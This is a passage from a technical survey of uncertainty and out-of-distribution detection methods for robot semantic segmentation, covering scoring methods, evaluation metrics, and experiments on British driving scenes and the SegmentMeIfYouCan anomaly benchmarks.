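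Fang and colleagues also consider a more realistic case, where developers work with a limited number of familiar datasets. Detection is then learnable under one condition, which they call compatibility. A single detector must be nearly the best available both at accepting the familiar data and at flagging every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. They conclude that we should not expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

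Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, even under a weaker definition that lets the required number of training examples vary from case to case without a common limit. But detection is learnable in this weaker sense if familiar and unfamiliar inputs always lie more than some known distance $\tau$ apart. The detector accepts an input if a training example lies within $\tau$ of it and flags everything else. If the familiar data also fits within a region of limited size, a single limit on the number of training examples holds for every case.

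For a robot, detection then depends on whether such a gap exists. It might for a horse, at least among features that represent shape well. A gap is much less plausible for roadside greenery, since one can imagine a continuous series of bushes from those in the training images to ones the network has never seen. The theorems show that a detector's success on real streets must depend on assumptions about those streets, which someone has to test. They don't show that a particular detector will fail there.

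### Scores from one pass or many

Besides the maximum softmax probability, a single run of the network provides the *entropy* of the probabilities:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is zero if one class has all the probability and is at its maximum, $\ln K$, if all classes are equally likely. It uses the whole distribution rather than just the top class. Both scores take very little compute, and both have the weakness of softmax. For example, the horse pixel with 93% for "person" has an entropy of 0.28, only about a quarter of the maximum for three classes.

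Another approach is to check whether several predictions agree. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network repeatedly on the same image, switching off a different random selection of its units each time. In an ensemble, developers train several networks independently on the same labelled data. Developers hope the predictions will agree where the training data determined the answer and differ elsewhere.

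With $M$ predictions $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$ for a pixel and their average $\bar p$, the *predictive entropy* is $H(\bar p)$. The *mutual information* subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\bigl(p^{(m)}\bigr)$$

Three invented pixels, with two classes and two passes each, show the difference:

| First pass | Second pass | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
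| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% person, 50% vegetation | 50% person, 50% vegetation | 0.69 | 0 |
| 99% person | 99% vegetation | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 99% person | 99% person | 0.06 | 0 |

Predictive entropy is high for the first two pixels, but mutual information is high only for the second, where the passes give conflicting predictions. Mutual information is the more common choice for estimating *epistemic* uncertainty, the part that more labelled data or a better model could remove. Both scores are low for the third pixel. If that pixel belongs to a horse, all the passes have misclassified it in the same way, and ordinary training does not prevent this.

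Running several passes per image takes more computing time. A perception system that processes 10 images per second, the rate in an example by Cheng and colleagues, has 100 milliseconds for each. If one pass takes 30 milliseconds, eight passes in succession take 240. Williams and colleagues found eight passes best for their dropout network and also tested ensembles of five and ten networks. Running an ensemble also requires holding several networks in memory or loading them in turn, and Angus and colleagues consider ensembles much less feasible for segmentation than for classifying whole images. Developers can avoid the repeated passes by training a single network to reproduce the dropout network's averaged output, but this requires another round of training.

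### Scores from features

A different family of scores examines the encoder's features. A pixel counts as uncertain if its feature $z$ lies far from those of the training data. The Mahalanobis distance is a common way to measure this:

$$d(z) = \min_k \sqrt{(z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_k)}$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the average feature of class $k$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With a single feature, $d$ is the number of standard deviations from the nearest class average.

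With several features, the covariance strongly affects the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose two features each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the centre by ordinary distance, and neither has an unusual value in either feature. Their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The second distance is larger because the training data would almost never combine a high value in one feature with a low value in the other.

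The distance needs only one pass, but developers must first estimate the averages and the covariance from the training features. Angus and colleagues tested a version that compares features at each image position separately, and they had to reduce each feature to 32 numbers. Their larger network still needed too much memory, so they tested the method only on the smaller one.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features with raw scores. It measures the part of a pixel's feature that lies outside the main directions in which the training features vary. If this residual has length $\lVert r \rVert$, ViM turns it into an extra raw score, $v = c\lVert r \rVert$, where the constant $c$ puts $v$ on the same scale as the others. The uncertainty score is the share that $v$ receives in softmax:

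$$u = \frac{e^{v}}{e^{v} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{l_k}}$$

If a pixel has raw scores $l_k$ of 1, 2 and 4, and $v$ is 2, the uncertainty is 10%. If the raw scores were −5, −4 and −2 instead, the ordinary class probabilities would be identical, but the uncertainty would rise to 98%. ViM is therefore sensitive to how high the raw scores are, while softmax over the known classes depends only on the differences between them. After an initial analysis of the training features, ViM needs one pass through the network and a small calculation per pixel.

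None of these feature scores can tell a horse from a person if the encoder gives both the same feature. The horse's distance to the "person" average is then as small as a real person's. ViM can't separate them either, because the raw scores it uses are computed from that same feature.

This can easily happen in a standard segmentation network, because its training rewards features that separate the listed classes. If people differ from roads, cars and vegetation mainly by an upright outline and a certain texture, the encoder can discard everything else about them, including whatever distinguishes them from a horse. Researchers call this *feature collapse*.

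*Deterministic uncertainty methods* try to prevent it by constraining the network during training, so that differences in the input produce differences of proportional size in the features. They do this by limiting how strongly each layer can magnify a difference. That limit alone isn't enough, because a network that gave every input the same feature would satisfy it too. Many networks, however, contain layers of the form $h(x) = x + g(x)$, which add a correction $g(x)$ to their input. If $g$ always shrinks differences to at most a fraction $c < 1$ of their size, then

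$$(1-c)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \;\le\; (1+c)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

With $c = 0.5$, two different inputs to the layer keep at least half the distance between them, so they can't collapse onto one point. The methods then score a pixel by how unusual its feature is. One version fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and adds them up into a density

$$q(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

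where $\pi_k$ is the share of class $k$ in the training data. A low density means high uncertainty. Other versions use Gaussian processes or RBF kernels.

These methods need only one pass, but developers can't add them to a trained network because the constraint applies during training. The inequality covers only layers of this form, and an encoder also has layers designed to discard detail. It also preserves differences between numbers, which may not match differences in meaning. For example, the pixel values of the same pavement in sunshine and in shadow may differ more than those of a person and a scarecrow.

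### Measuring a score on 100 pixels

To find out whether a score works, researchers apply it to labelled images, where they know which pixels the network got wrong. Suppose a network labels 80 of 100 pixels correctly, and an uncertainty score sorts the pixels into four groups:

| Group | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (most certain) | 24 | 1 |
| B | 40 | 3 |
| C | 12 | 6 |
| D (least certain) | 4 | 10 |

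A robot needs a threshold. If it treats groups A and B as certain, the pixels fall into four categories:

| | Certain | Uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 64 | 16 |
| Wrong | 4 | 16 |

Williams and colleagues treat right pixels as the positive class and "certain" as the prediction that a pixel is right. The *true positive rate* is the share of right pixels that are certain, which is 64 of 80, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong pixels that are certain, which is 4 of 20, or 20%.

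Both rates change with the threshold. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, and the area under it is the **AUROC**. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen right pixel has a higher certainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The example has 80 × 20 = 1,600 such pairs. The right pixel scores higher in 1,216 of them and ties in 256, so the AUROC is (1,216 + 128) / 1,600 = 0.84. A random ranking would give 0.5 on average. Making wrong pixels the positive class and reversing the ranking leaves the AUROC unchanged.

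The **area under the precision-recall curve** (AUPR or AUPRC) does depend on whether right or wrong pixels count as positives. With right pixels as positives, *precision* is the share of certain pixels that are right, here 64 of 68 or 94%, and *recall* is the true positive rate. The area is the average precision as recall rises from 0 to 1, which is 0.93 for the four groups. With wrong pixels as positives, precision is the share of uncertain pixels that are wrong, and the area drops to 0.56.

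Both figures come from the same score. A random score would get 0.80 in the first case and 0.20 in the second, because these are the shares of pixels classified correctly and incorrectly. An AUPR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the positive class and its frequency, which is why Hendrycks and Gimpel list the value for a random detector.

**False positives at 95% detection** (often FPR95) is the false positive rate at the threshold where the score detects 95% of the positives. If right pixels are the positives, the robot must accept 76 of the 80. To do so, it has to treat groups A to C as certain, which means also accepting 10 of the 20 wrong pixels, so 50% of the errors are missed. If wrong pixels are the positives, the robot must flag 19 of the 20. To do so, it has to flag groups B to D, which include 56 of the 80 right pixels, so the false alarm rate is 70%.

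Studies of unfamiliar objects usually make OOD pixels the positive class, as Angus and colleagues do, so a false positive is a familiar pixel flagged as OOD. For Williams and colleagues, a false positive is a wrong label that the robot accepts. Angus and colleagues also propose *MaxIoU*. At each threshold, they divide the number of correctly flagged pixels by the number that are either flagged or OOD, and they report the highest result. If the mislabelled pixels in the example were also the OOD ones, MaxIoU would be 0.44, reached by flagging groups C and D.

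### Which mistakes matter to a robot

Williams and colleagues use another measure that is easier to picture, called **misclassification detection accuracy**, $A_{MD}$. It is the share of pixels where the network is either right and certain or wrong and uncertain, both of which they regard as safe. With groups A and B treated as certain, $A_{MD}$ is 64 + 16 = 80%.

A robot that trusted every pixel would also get 80%, because the network is right that often. Treating group C as certain too raises the score to 86%, but it also raises the number of wrong pixels the robot trusts from 4 to 10. The score improves because $A_{MD}$ weights both kinds of mistake equally.

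A robot usually shouldn't. Williams and colleagues argue that accidents arise when a system is confident and wrong. If the network confidently labels a horse's flank as road, the planner may drive into it. If it labels a stretch of real road correctly but marks it as uncertain, the robot may slow down or go around it, which wastes time but is less hazardous. They therefore also report an F-score that gives more weight to precision than to recall. With right pixels as positives, it is

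$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,TP}{1.25\,TP + FP + 0.25\,FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the right and certain pixels, $FP$ the wrong and certain ones, and $FN$ the right and uncertain ones. The two measures recommend different thresholds:

| Groups treated as certain | Right and certain | Wrong and certain | $A_{MD}$ | $F_{0.5}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 24 | 1 | 43% | 0.67 |
| A and B | 64 | 4 | 80% | 0.91 |
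| A to C | 76 | 10 | 86% | 0.90 |
| All | 80 | 20 | 80% | 0.83 |

Developers could also assign penalties directly, for example by making a confident error count ten times as much as a needless doubt. Trusting groups A and B then gives a total penalty of 4 × 10 + 16 = 56, compared with 104 for A to C and 66 for A alone. If a confident error counts twenty times as much, trusting only group A gives the lowest total, at 76 compared with 96 for A and B. At a hundred times, the robot would do best to trust no pixels.

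The right ratio depends on how the labels are used. As Williams and colleagues point out, software that works out the robot's position can often discard a wrong label because it doesn't fit the geometry of the scene. A map built from many views can use the most common label. Confident errors matter less in these cases. Needless doubt matters more if it makes a vehicle brake hard in front of traffic.

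AUROC is useful for comparing scores because it doesn't require choosing a ratio, but it doesn't measure how often the network is right. A network that mislabelled 80 of 100 pixels could have the same AUROC of 0.84 and be useless for driving. Williams and colleagues therefore report the share of pixels that are both right and certain, alongside their threshold-based measures. In the example, that share is 64% if groups A and B count as certain.

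All these measures count pixels, but whether an error could cause a collision depends on which object the wrong pixels belong to. The four wrong pixels that the network trusts in the example could be scattered along the edge of a pavement, where they would do little harm, or they could be the only pixels that show a distant child.

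## Experiment: trained on city streets, tested from London to the Scottish Highlands

In a 2024 study, Williams and colleagues applied these measures to real driving images. They trained a segmentation network on city streets, most of them German, then measured how well its uncertainty scores identified its errors in London, the New Forest and the Scottish Highlands. This directly tests whether a standard segmentation network can detect when its surroundings have become unfamiliar.

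### The network and the images

The network was DeepLabV3+, a segmentation design from 2018, with a ResNet18 encoder. Williams chose ResNet18, the smallest of the commonly used ResNets, because a mobile robot has limited memory and processing time. The input images were only 256 by 256 pixels, so distant objects covered just a few pixels.

The segmentation network learned from the Cityscapes training set, which has about 3,000 labelled images. Cityscapes contains only daytime scenes from spring, summer and autumn, in bright but not sunny conditions.

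The test images come from the SAX project. The London images resemble Cityscapes most, though the road markings, signs and buildings differ, and some are dark with light rain. The New Forest images show small towns and the surrounding countryside, with less distinct road edges and free-roaming horses, cows and donkeys. The Highland images come from in and around the Ardverikie Estate, often away from public roads. There, the "road" label often covers gravel or dirt tracks, and "terrain" covers heather moorland instead of the patches of grass it covers in Cityscapes.

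The labels use the Cityscapes classes. If an object fits none of these classes, any label the network gives it counts as an error. A bus stop in London or a loch in the Highlands therefore always lowers the network's accuracy, and a good uncertainty score should flag it. Williams deliberately chose images with such objects, so the error rates don't estimate how often the network would be wrong on an average drive.

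### How well the scores ranked right above wrong

The network's accuracy fell as the scenes became less like Cityscapes. It labelled 57.1% of pixels correctly in London, 53.8% in the New Forest and 39.4% in the Highlands.

The table gives the AUROC of each score for separating correctly classified pixels from misclassified ones. The last column is for KITTI, a set of driving images from Karlsruhe, Germany, that is closer to the training data than any of the British settings.

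| Score | London | New Forest | Highlands | KITTI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 0.723 | 0.686 | 0.674 | 0.785 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.725 | 0.815 |
| Dropout, predictive entropy | 0.727 | 0.739 | 0.735 | 0.864 |
| Ensemble of five, predictive entropy | 0.630 | 0.645 | 0.629 | 0.845 |
| Ensemble of five, mutual information | 0.551 | 0.612 | 0.532 | 0.705 |
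| Mahalanobis distance | 0.620 | 0.605 | 0.607 | 0.575 |
| ViM | 0.635 | 0.700 | 0.640 | 0.714 |
| Deterministic uncertainty method | 0.483 | 0.565 | 0.510 | 0.501 |

Even in the Highlands, the softmax score ranks a correctly classified pixel above a misclassified one about 67% of the time. This is better than chance but a poor basis for deciding where to drive.

Dropout did best in all four places. Its predictive entropy scored 0.864 in Karlsruhe, but no score in the table exceeded 0.774 in Britain. The score for the ensemble's predictive entropy dropped the most, from 0.845 in Karlsruhe to 0.630 in London. Doubling the ensemble to ten networks didn't help (0.603 in London and 0.608 in the Highlands). A plausible explanation is that the networks all learned from the same Cityscapes images and so made many of the same mistakes, which would make their predictions agree where they should have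 differed. The ensembles were worse than the single network at signalling their errors, even though they labelled more pixels correctly (at least 62% in London).

Resemblance to the training data can't be the whole explanation, because the same ensemble of five also reached 0.803 on WildDash, a collection of dashcam images from around the world. That was the best result of any standard score on that set.

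The deterministic uncertainty method performed close to chance everywhere, despite the constraint on its training. In the Highlands, its highest misclassification detection accuracy ($A_{MD}$, the share of pixels that are either right and certain or wrong and uncertain) came from a threshold that marked every pixel as uncertain. The resulting score of 64.9% was therefore just the share of pixels the network misclassified.

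Some of the softmax score's weakness comes from the softmax function itself. Williams and colleagues tried a variant trained only on labelled Cityscapes images that scored each pixel by its cosine similarity to the nearest class prototype, which softmax discards. Its AUROC was 0.803 in London, 0.774 in the New Forest and 0.720 in the Highlands. It beat softmax in all three places and, with a single pass through the network, roughly matched dropout outside London.

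Running more passes per image slows processing, which matters on a robot. On an Nvidia V100, a data-centre graphics processor, the plain network processed 159 images per second and the dropout network 20. The ensemble of five networks processed 27 per second with all of them in memory, but only 5 when the computer loaded them one at a time.

### What a robot would trust in the Highlands

AUROC doesn't measure what fraction of the pixels a robot trusts are misclassified. Williams and colleagues don't report this fraction, but it can be calculated from other numbers in their paper.

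In the Highlands, the softmax score reached a maximum $A_{MD}$ of 65.7%. At that threshold, 16.4% of all pixels were right and certain, so the other 49.3% in a safe state were wrong and uncertain. The network labelled 39.4% of pixels correctly and 60.6% wrongly, so 60.6% − 49.3% = 11.3% were wrong and certain. A robot that relied on the certain pixels would use 16.4% + 11.3% = 27.7% of the image, and about 41% of those pixels (11.3 / 27.7) would be wrong.

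The calculation holds only if the 39.4% accuracy and the softmax score come from the same network. Williams describes the softmax baseline as a network trained in the ordinary way on the source domain alone, and gives 39.4% as the accuracy of a network trained only on Cityscapes. The published scores are consistent with this. The softmax score's highest $A_{MD}$ and highest $F_{0.5}$ occur at different thresholds, and both values are possible only if the network's accuracy is between about 38.8% and 40.2%. Across that range, 39% to 42% of trusted pixels would be wrong.

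The same arithmetic gives the following results for all three British settings:

| Softmax score at its highest $A_{MD}$ | London | New Forest | Highlands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right and certain | 44.4% | 39.6% | 16.4% |
| Wrong and certain | 18.4% | 19.0% | 11.3% |
| Right and uncertain | 12.7% | 14.2% | 23.0% |
| Wrong and uncertain | 24.5% | 27.2% | 49.3% |
| Share of certain pixels that are wrong | 29% | 32% | 41% |

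In the Highlands, the score flagged 81% of the errors, but it also flagged 58% of the correct pixels. So many pixels were wrong that the 19% of errors it missed still made up a large part of what the robot would trust. Flagging every pixel would have given an $A_{MD}$ of 60.6%, only five points lower than the score's.

For comparison, *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) tested a standard baseline on Cityscapes, the setting it was trained for, and 92.6% of the predictions that counted as certain were right. The comparison is only rough because that study used a different network and its own threshold for certainty.

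Most of the difference between London and the Highlands comes from the network making more errors in the Highlands. The softmax score ranked pixels only somewhat worse, with AUROC falling from 0.723 to 0.674. If 42% of correct pixels and 19% of wrong ones were still trusted, as in the Highlands, but the network were right about 90% of pixels, only about 5% of the trusted pixels would be wrong. An uncertainty score of the same quality therefore protects a robot less where the network makes more errors.

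Between the New Forest and the Highlands, the average AUROC of the softmax and feature-based scores fell by only 5%. Their average AUPR fell by 27%, which Williams and colleagues take as a sign that these scores work poorly under large shifts. They treat AUPR as independent of the network's accuracy, but when correctly classified pixels are the positives, a random score's AUPR equals the accuracy, which also fell by 27%. AUROC is therefore the better guide to how much the ranking deteriorated.

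A stricter threshold on this score probably would not have solved the problem. The score's AUPR in the Highlands was only 0.525, and it would have been higher if a large group of very confident pixels had been almost all correct. Dropout with mutual information as the score worked better, and the published figures imply that about 24% of its trusted pixels were wrong. It did better partly because the dropout network labelled about 48% of Highland pixels correctly to begin with.

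All these thresholds were chosen using the correct labels for the test images to get the best results, so 65.7% is the most the softmax score could achieve on these images. A robot's developers would have to set their threshold before the robot reached the Highlands.

### Training on more varied images

A second set of experiments in the same study gives good reason to doubt that standard segmentation networks are simply bad at detecting their own errors in unfamiliar places, even though the results so far might suggest this.

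Williams and colleagues trained the same kind of network on Berkeley DeepDrive (BDD) instead of Cityscapes. BDD contains 10,000 labelled images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, about 7,000 of them for training. It uses the same classes as Cityscapes but covers day and night as well as rain, snow and fog. The table shows how the AUROC changed, with the Cityscapes-trained result first in each cell.

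| Score | London | New Forest | Highlands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 0.723 → 0.825 | 0.686 → 0.819 | 0.674 → 0.810 |
| Dropout, predictive entropy | 0.727 → 0.834 | 0.739 → 0.841 | 0.735 → 0.822 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 0.755 → 0.808 | 0.774 → 0.816 | 0.725 → 0.739 |
| Ensemble of ten, predictive entropy | 0.603 → 0.785 | 0.629 → 0.854 | 0.608 → 0.866 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.620 → 0.605 | 0.605 → 0.599 | 0.607 → 0.563 |
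| ViM | 0.635 → 0.663 | 0.700 → 0.664 | 0.640 → 0.560 |
| Deterministic uncertainty method | 0.483 → 0.480 | 0.565 → 0.431 | 0.510 → 0.398 |

The plain softmax score, which needs no extra computation, now did better in the Highlands than any score in the first table did anywhere in Britain. The ensemble went from one of the weakest methods to the strongest there, and its AUROC rose with distance from the city, from 0.785 in London to 0.866 in the Highlands.

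The published figures imply that about 20% of the pixels a robot trusted on the softmax score in the Highlands would be wrong, half the earlier share. With the ensemble of ten, between 13% and 19% would be wrong. The network's labels improved less than its uncertainty estimates, with about 45% of Highland pixels labelled correctly, up from 39%.

BDD probably contains little heather moorland and few Scottish estate tracks, so the network could still misclassify more than half of the Highland pixels while indicating much better which ones it got wrong. This is encouraging because no developer can collect images of every place a robot might end up.

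BDD is both larger and more varied than Cityscapes, and the experiment doesn't show which difference led to the improvement. Williams and colleagues didn't train on 3,000 varied images or 7,000 uniform ones to separate the two effects. They attribute the improvement to both, because a larger and more diverse dataset gives the network a more general representation of each class.

They also report that BDD improved both families of methods on every metric. That is true of the averages, but the three scores at the bottom of the table, which rely on distances or densities in the features, got worse in the Highlands. This may be because more varied training images spread the features of each class more widely, so an unfamiliar pixel is less likely to fall outside them. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest that a narrow source domain may be easier to separate from everything else, though they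 are discussing their own network, γ-SSL, which also learns from unlabelled images of the target domain.

Developers therefore can't choose a score based on its name or its theory. In a Highlands test, dropout would have performed much better than ensembles if the training set was Cityscapes, but ensembles would have performed better if it was BDD.

### A pretrained network on the same images

A small network with low-resolution input may also be unusually bad at this. *Masked γ-SSL* (Williams, Gadd and colleagues, 2024) reused the SAX labels to test a more modern network, Mask2Former. Its encoder started from DINOv2, a general-purpose model pretrained on large, varied collections of unlabelled images. The baselines were then trained on labelled Cityscapes images, as before.

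The follow-up doesn't report AUROC. The table therefore compares the highest $F_{0.5}$.

| Network and score | Cityscapes | London | New Forest | Highlands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18, softmax (first study) | not reported | 0.726 | 0.687 | 0.555 |
| DINOv2, softmax | 0.944 | 0.881 | 0.883 | 0.805 |
| DINOv2 with frozen encoder, softmax | 0.933 | 0.899 | 0.916 | 0.857 |
| DINOv2, ensemble of five | 0.944 | 0.939 | 0.940 | 0.894 |

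The DINOv2 network did much better than ResNet18 in the Highlands. At the threshold with the highest $F_{0.5}$, about 44% of the Highland pixels that ResNet18 treated as certain were wrong. According to the published figures, that share was no more than 23% for the single DINOv2 network and no more than 13% for the ensemble. The robot would also have many more usable pixels, because 46% of all pixels were both correct and certain with the single DINOv2 network, compared with 21% for ResNet18.

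$F_{0.5}$ rises when a network labels more pixels correctly, even if its uncertainty score ranks them no better, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from better labels and how much from better detection of errors. Both help a robot, but only better detection would show that the network had become better at signalling unfamiliar input.

The third row of the table bears more directly on that question. It shows a version in which the encoder kept its DINOv2 weights and only the rest of the network was trained on Cityscapes. This version did slightly worse on Cityscapes but better in all three British settings, with the largest improvement in the Highlands. Training the encoder on city streets seems to have removed information that helped detect errors elsewhere, which fits the theory of feature collapse.

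Even so, the single DINOv2 network's $F_{0.5}$ fell from 0.944 on Cityscapes to 0.805 in the Highlands, and the score for the same kind of network with dropout fell from 0.935 to 0.803. The ensemble was the most robust to the shift, but a robot would need to run five of these networks for every image.

### Limits of the design

Neither study tests whether a robot can detect that it has left its ODD. Williams defines the ODD by the labelled training images rather than by a written list of conditions. The measures compare pixels only with other pixels from the same place, so they don't show whether uncertainty would rise when a vehicle turned off a city street onto an estate track.

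Testing that would require fixing a threshold or an average score per image in advance, driving from one setting into the other, and recording when the alarm went off. The 2024 study keeps the same threshold across settings only for γ-SSL. For the standard scores, it picks a new best threshold in each setting.

All three SAX settings are also in Britain, and a single project collected the images. Its camera differed from the one used for Cityscapes, which may explain part of the drop in performance between Cityscapes and London. The further drop from London to the Highlands is harder to explain by the camera, because the SAX settings share a camera type. The tables give one figure for each method, with no spread over repeated training runs, so small differences such as 0.725 against 0.735 deserve little weight. The follow-up comes from the same group, so it isn't an independent replication.

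Finally, the AUROC counts every wrong pixel the same, regardless of the cause. In the Highlands, the network might fail to recognise a gravel track as road, or it might mislabel a loch because it has no class for one. A score could detect one kind of error well and the other badly, but the AUROC would combine both results into a single number. Separating them requires test images in which only the unknown objects count as positives.

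## Experiment: objects the network has never seen

Several public benchmarks test only how well a method detects unknown objects. Each photograph shows a street with an object that fits none of the Cityscapes classes, such as lost cargo or an animal, and annotators have marked that object pixel by pixel. The method gives every pixel a score, which should be high on the object and low everywhere else. The benchmarks don't measure whether the network labels the rest of the scene correctly.

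### Three sets of photographs

LostAndFound, from 2016, was the first dataset built to test whether a network can find small obstacles on the road. According to *From Pixel to Mask* (Zhao, Li and Guo, 2025), it has 2,104 images from 13 street scenes, with 37 kinds of obstacle. The images were recorded in Germany with the same setup as Cityscapes, so only the obstacles look unfamiliar to a network trained on Cityscapes. The labels cover only the road and the objects on it.

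Chan, Lis and colleagues point out in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* that LostAndFound labels children and bicycles as unknown objects, although both appear in the Cityscapes training images. They removed the LostAndFound images of children and bicycles, along with some labelling mistakes. The cleaned version, LostAndFound-NoKnown, has 1,043 test images.

SegmentMeIfYouCan (SMIYC), the benchmark that Chan and colleagues released in 2021, has two tracks. The anomaly track measures whether a method can pick out anything that fits none of the 19 Cityscapes classes. Its 100 web photographs show 26 types of unknown object, which can appear anywhere and fill between 0.5% and 40% of the image. The obstacle track measures whether the road ahead is clear. Its 327 photographs show 31 kinds of obstacle, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, sometimes at night or in snow, and only pixels on the road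 count. Chan and colleagues keep the correct labels for both tracks private, so researchers must submit their predictions to a server.

The main measures are average precision (AP), with the unknown object's pixels as positives, and the false positive rate when 95% of those pixels are detected (FPR95). On the obstacle track, obstacles cover 0.12% of the average image and the road covers 39%, so random scores would give an AP of about 0.3%. They would give about 0.8% on LostAndFound-NoKnown and 14% on the anomaly track.

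### From 16% to 95%

The table combines results from the survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) with those that Vojíř, Šochman and Matas collected in *PixOOD* (2025) to compare with their own method. Each cell gives AP, then FPR95, both in percent.

| Method | Trained on pasted-in objects? | Anomaly track | Obstacle track | LostAndFound-NoKnown |
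| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | No | not reported | 15.7 / 16.6 | 30.1 / 33.2 |
| ODIN | No | 33.1 / 71.7 | 22.1 / 15.3 | 52.9 / 30.0 |
| Dropout | No | not reported | 4.9 / 50.3 | 36.8 / 35.6 |
| Ensemble | No | not reported | 1.1 / 77.2 | 2.9 / 82.0 |
| PixOOD (best version for each track) | No | 86.0 / 25.0 | 88.9 / 0.3 | 85.1 / 4.5 |
| RbA | No | 86.1 / 15.9 | 87.9 / 3.3 | not reported |
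| RbA | Yes | 94.5 / 4.6 | 95.1 / 0.08 | 79.3 / 22.6 |
| UNO | Yes | 96.3 / 2.0 | 93.2 / 0.2 | not reported |

RbA with pasted-in objects raises far fewer false alarms than softmax. An average image on the obstacle track has about 2,500 obstacle pixels and 810,000 road pixels. To catch 95% of the obstacle pixels, softmax would also flag about 135,000 road pixels, so fewer than 2% of the pixels it flagged would be obstacles. To catch the same share, RbA would flag about 650 road pixels, and nearly 80% of the pixels it flagged would be obstacles.

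Ensembles and dropout do surprisingly badly here, given how well they ranked errors in some of the Highland tests. On the obstacle track, the ensemble barely beats a random score. This may be because its members disagree most along the edges between regions, which cover far more pixels than a small obstacle does. But the methods in the table also use different segmentation networks, so the scores aren't the only difference between them.

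The newest results exceed those in the table by at most a fraction of a point. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) reports a best AP of 96.6% on the anomaly track, for its own method, and 95.3% on the obstacle track, for MultiShiftSeg. It also lists RbA at 91.8% on the obstacle track, where Shoeb and colleagues report 95.1%. Because papers can differ this much on the same method, a lead of a point or two among the top methods means little.

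### What the leading methods add

Most of the leading methods train on substitutes for unknown objects. In *outlier exposure*, developers cut objects out of a general photo collection such as COCO, paste them into street scenes and train the network to give them a high uncertainty score. Shoeb and colleagues measured the effect of this training with the rest of the network unchanged. On the obstacle track, a network with a DINOv2 encoder got an AP of 42.7% with the entropy of its softmax probabilities as the score. Training it to raise that entropy on objects from COCO increased the AP to 81.5% and reduced the FPR95 from 4.3% to 1.0%.

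In their experiments, the training made the network worse at labelling the familiar classes, by about two points on the usual measure of overlap between predicted and correct regions. The test objects may also no longer count as unknown, because a network trained on cut-out horses has seen horses, even if nobody gave it a class for them. Shoeb and colleagues worry about overfitting to the pasted objects and note that little research examines how the choice of objects affects the results. Vojíř and colleagues object on principle, because choosing the substitutes means making assumptions about what an anomaly will look like.

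Many of the leaders also build on Mask2Former, which doesn't classify each pixel separately. It proposes a set of masks, each covering a region of the image, and gives every mask $i$ a probability $p_i(k)$ for each class $k$. If $m_i$ is the degree, from 0 to 1, to which a pixel belongs to mask $i$, the pixel's score for class $k$ is

$$q_k = \sum_i p_i(k)\, m_i$$

These class scores don't have to add up to 1, so they can all be low at once. RbA, short for "rejected by all", makes use of this. Its uncertainty score is

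$$u = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \tanh(q_k)$$

Suppose a road pixel scores 0.98 for "road" and almost nothing for the other classes. Its uncertainty is −0.75. If a pixel on a horse belongs only weakly to a "person" mask and scores 0.18 for that class, its uncertainty is much higher, at −0.18, a difference that softmax would have hidden.

Masks also help a method treat an object as a whole instead of as scattered pixels. But RbA and UNO use an encoder with about 200 million parameters, which Shoeb and colleagues consider impractical for real-time use on a vehicle.

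Large pretrained encoders are the third ingredient, and PixOOD uses one without pasted-in objects. It keeps the encoder, DINOv2, frozen and summarises the training features of each class by up to 1,000 reference points. For each patch of a new image, it combines the class score from a small classifier with the distance to the nearest reference point, then calculates how unusual that combination would be for familiar data. Across three sets of road images, the average AP was 73.9% for the classifier's softmax score alone, 81.1% for the distance alone, and 94.8% for the full method.

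PixOOD is slow, however. At its most accurate setting, it takes about 4.7 seconds to process an image of 2,000 by 1,000 pixels. A delivery robot at 6 km/h would travel almost 8 metres in that time. Skipping the step that sharpens the feature map cuts the processing time to 1.2 seconds but lowers the accuracy.

### High scores with missed objects

The benchmark's object-level measure, the mean F1, suggests that the problem is further from solved than an AP of 95% implies. It compares connected regions instead of pixels, so a distant box counts as much as a nearby one. On the obstacle track, RbA's mean F1 is only 57%, and the best in the survey is 78%. Even these figures overstate how well the networks would perform on a robot, because the benchmark uses the correct labels to choose the threshold, which a robot's developers could rarely do, and discards predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels.

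Average precision (AP) can also hide a complete failure on a few objects. One method in the survey, LR, has an AP of 83.7% on LostAndFound-NoKnown but an FPR95 of 100%, meaning it has to flag the entire road to reach 95% detection. LR relies on a general-purpose segmentation model that outlines an object only when prompted, so an object without a prompt gets no mask.

Restricting the test to the road also makes it easier. Vojíř and colleagues compared results for road pixels alone with results for the whole image on two other datasets. UNO's average AP fell from 95.2% on the road to 85.2% on the whole image, and its FPR95 rose from 1.5% to 4.3%. Knowing where the road is solves part of the problem, but a robot normally has to get this information from a segmentation network.

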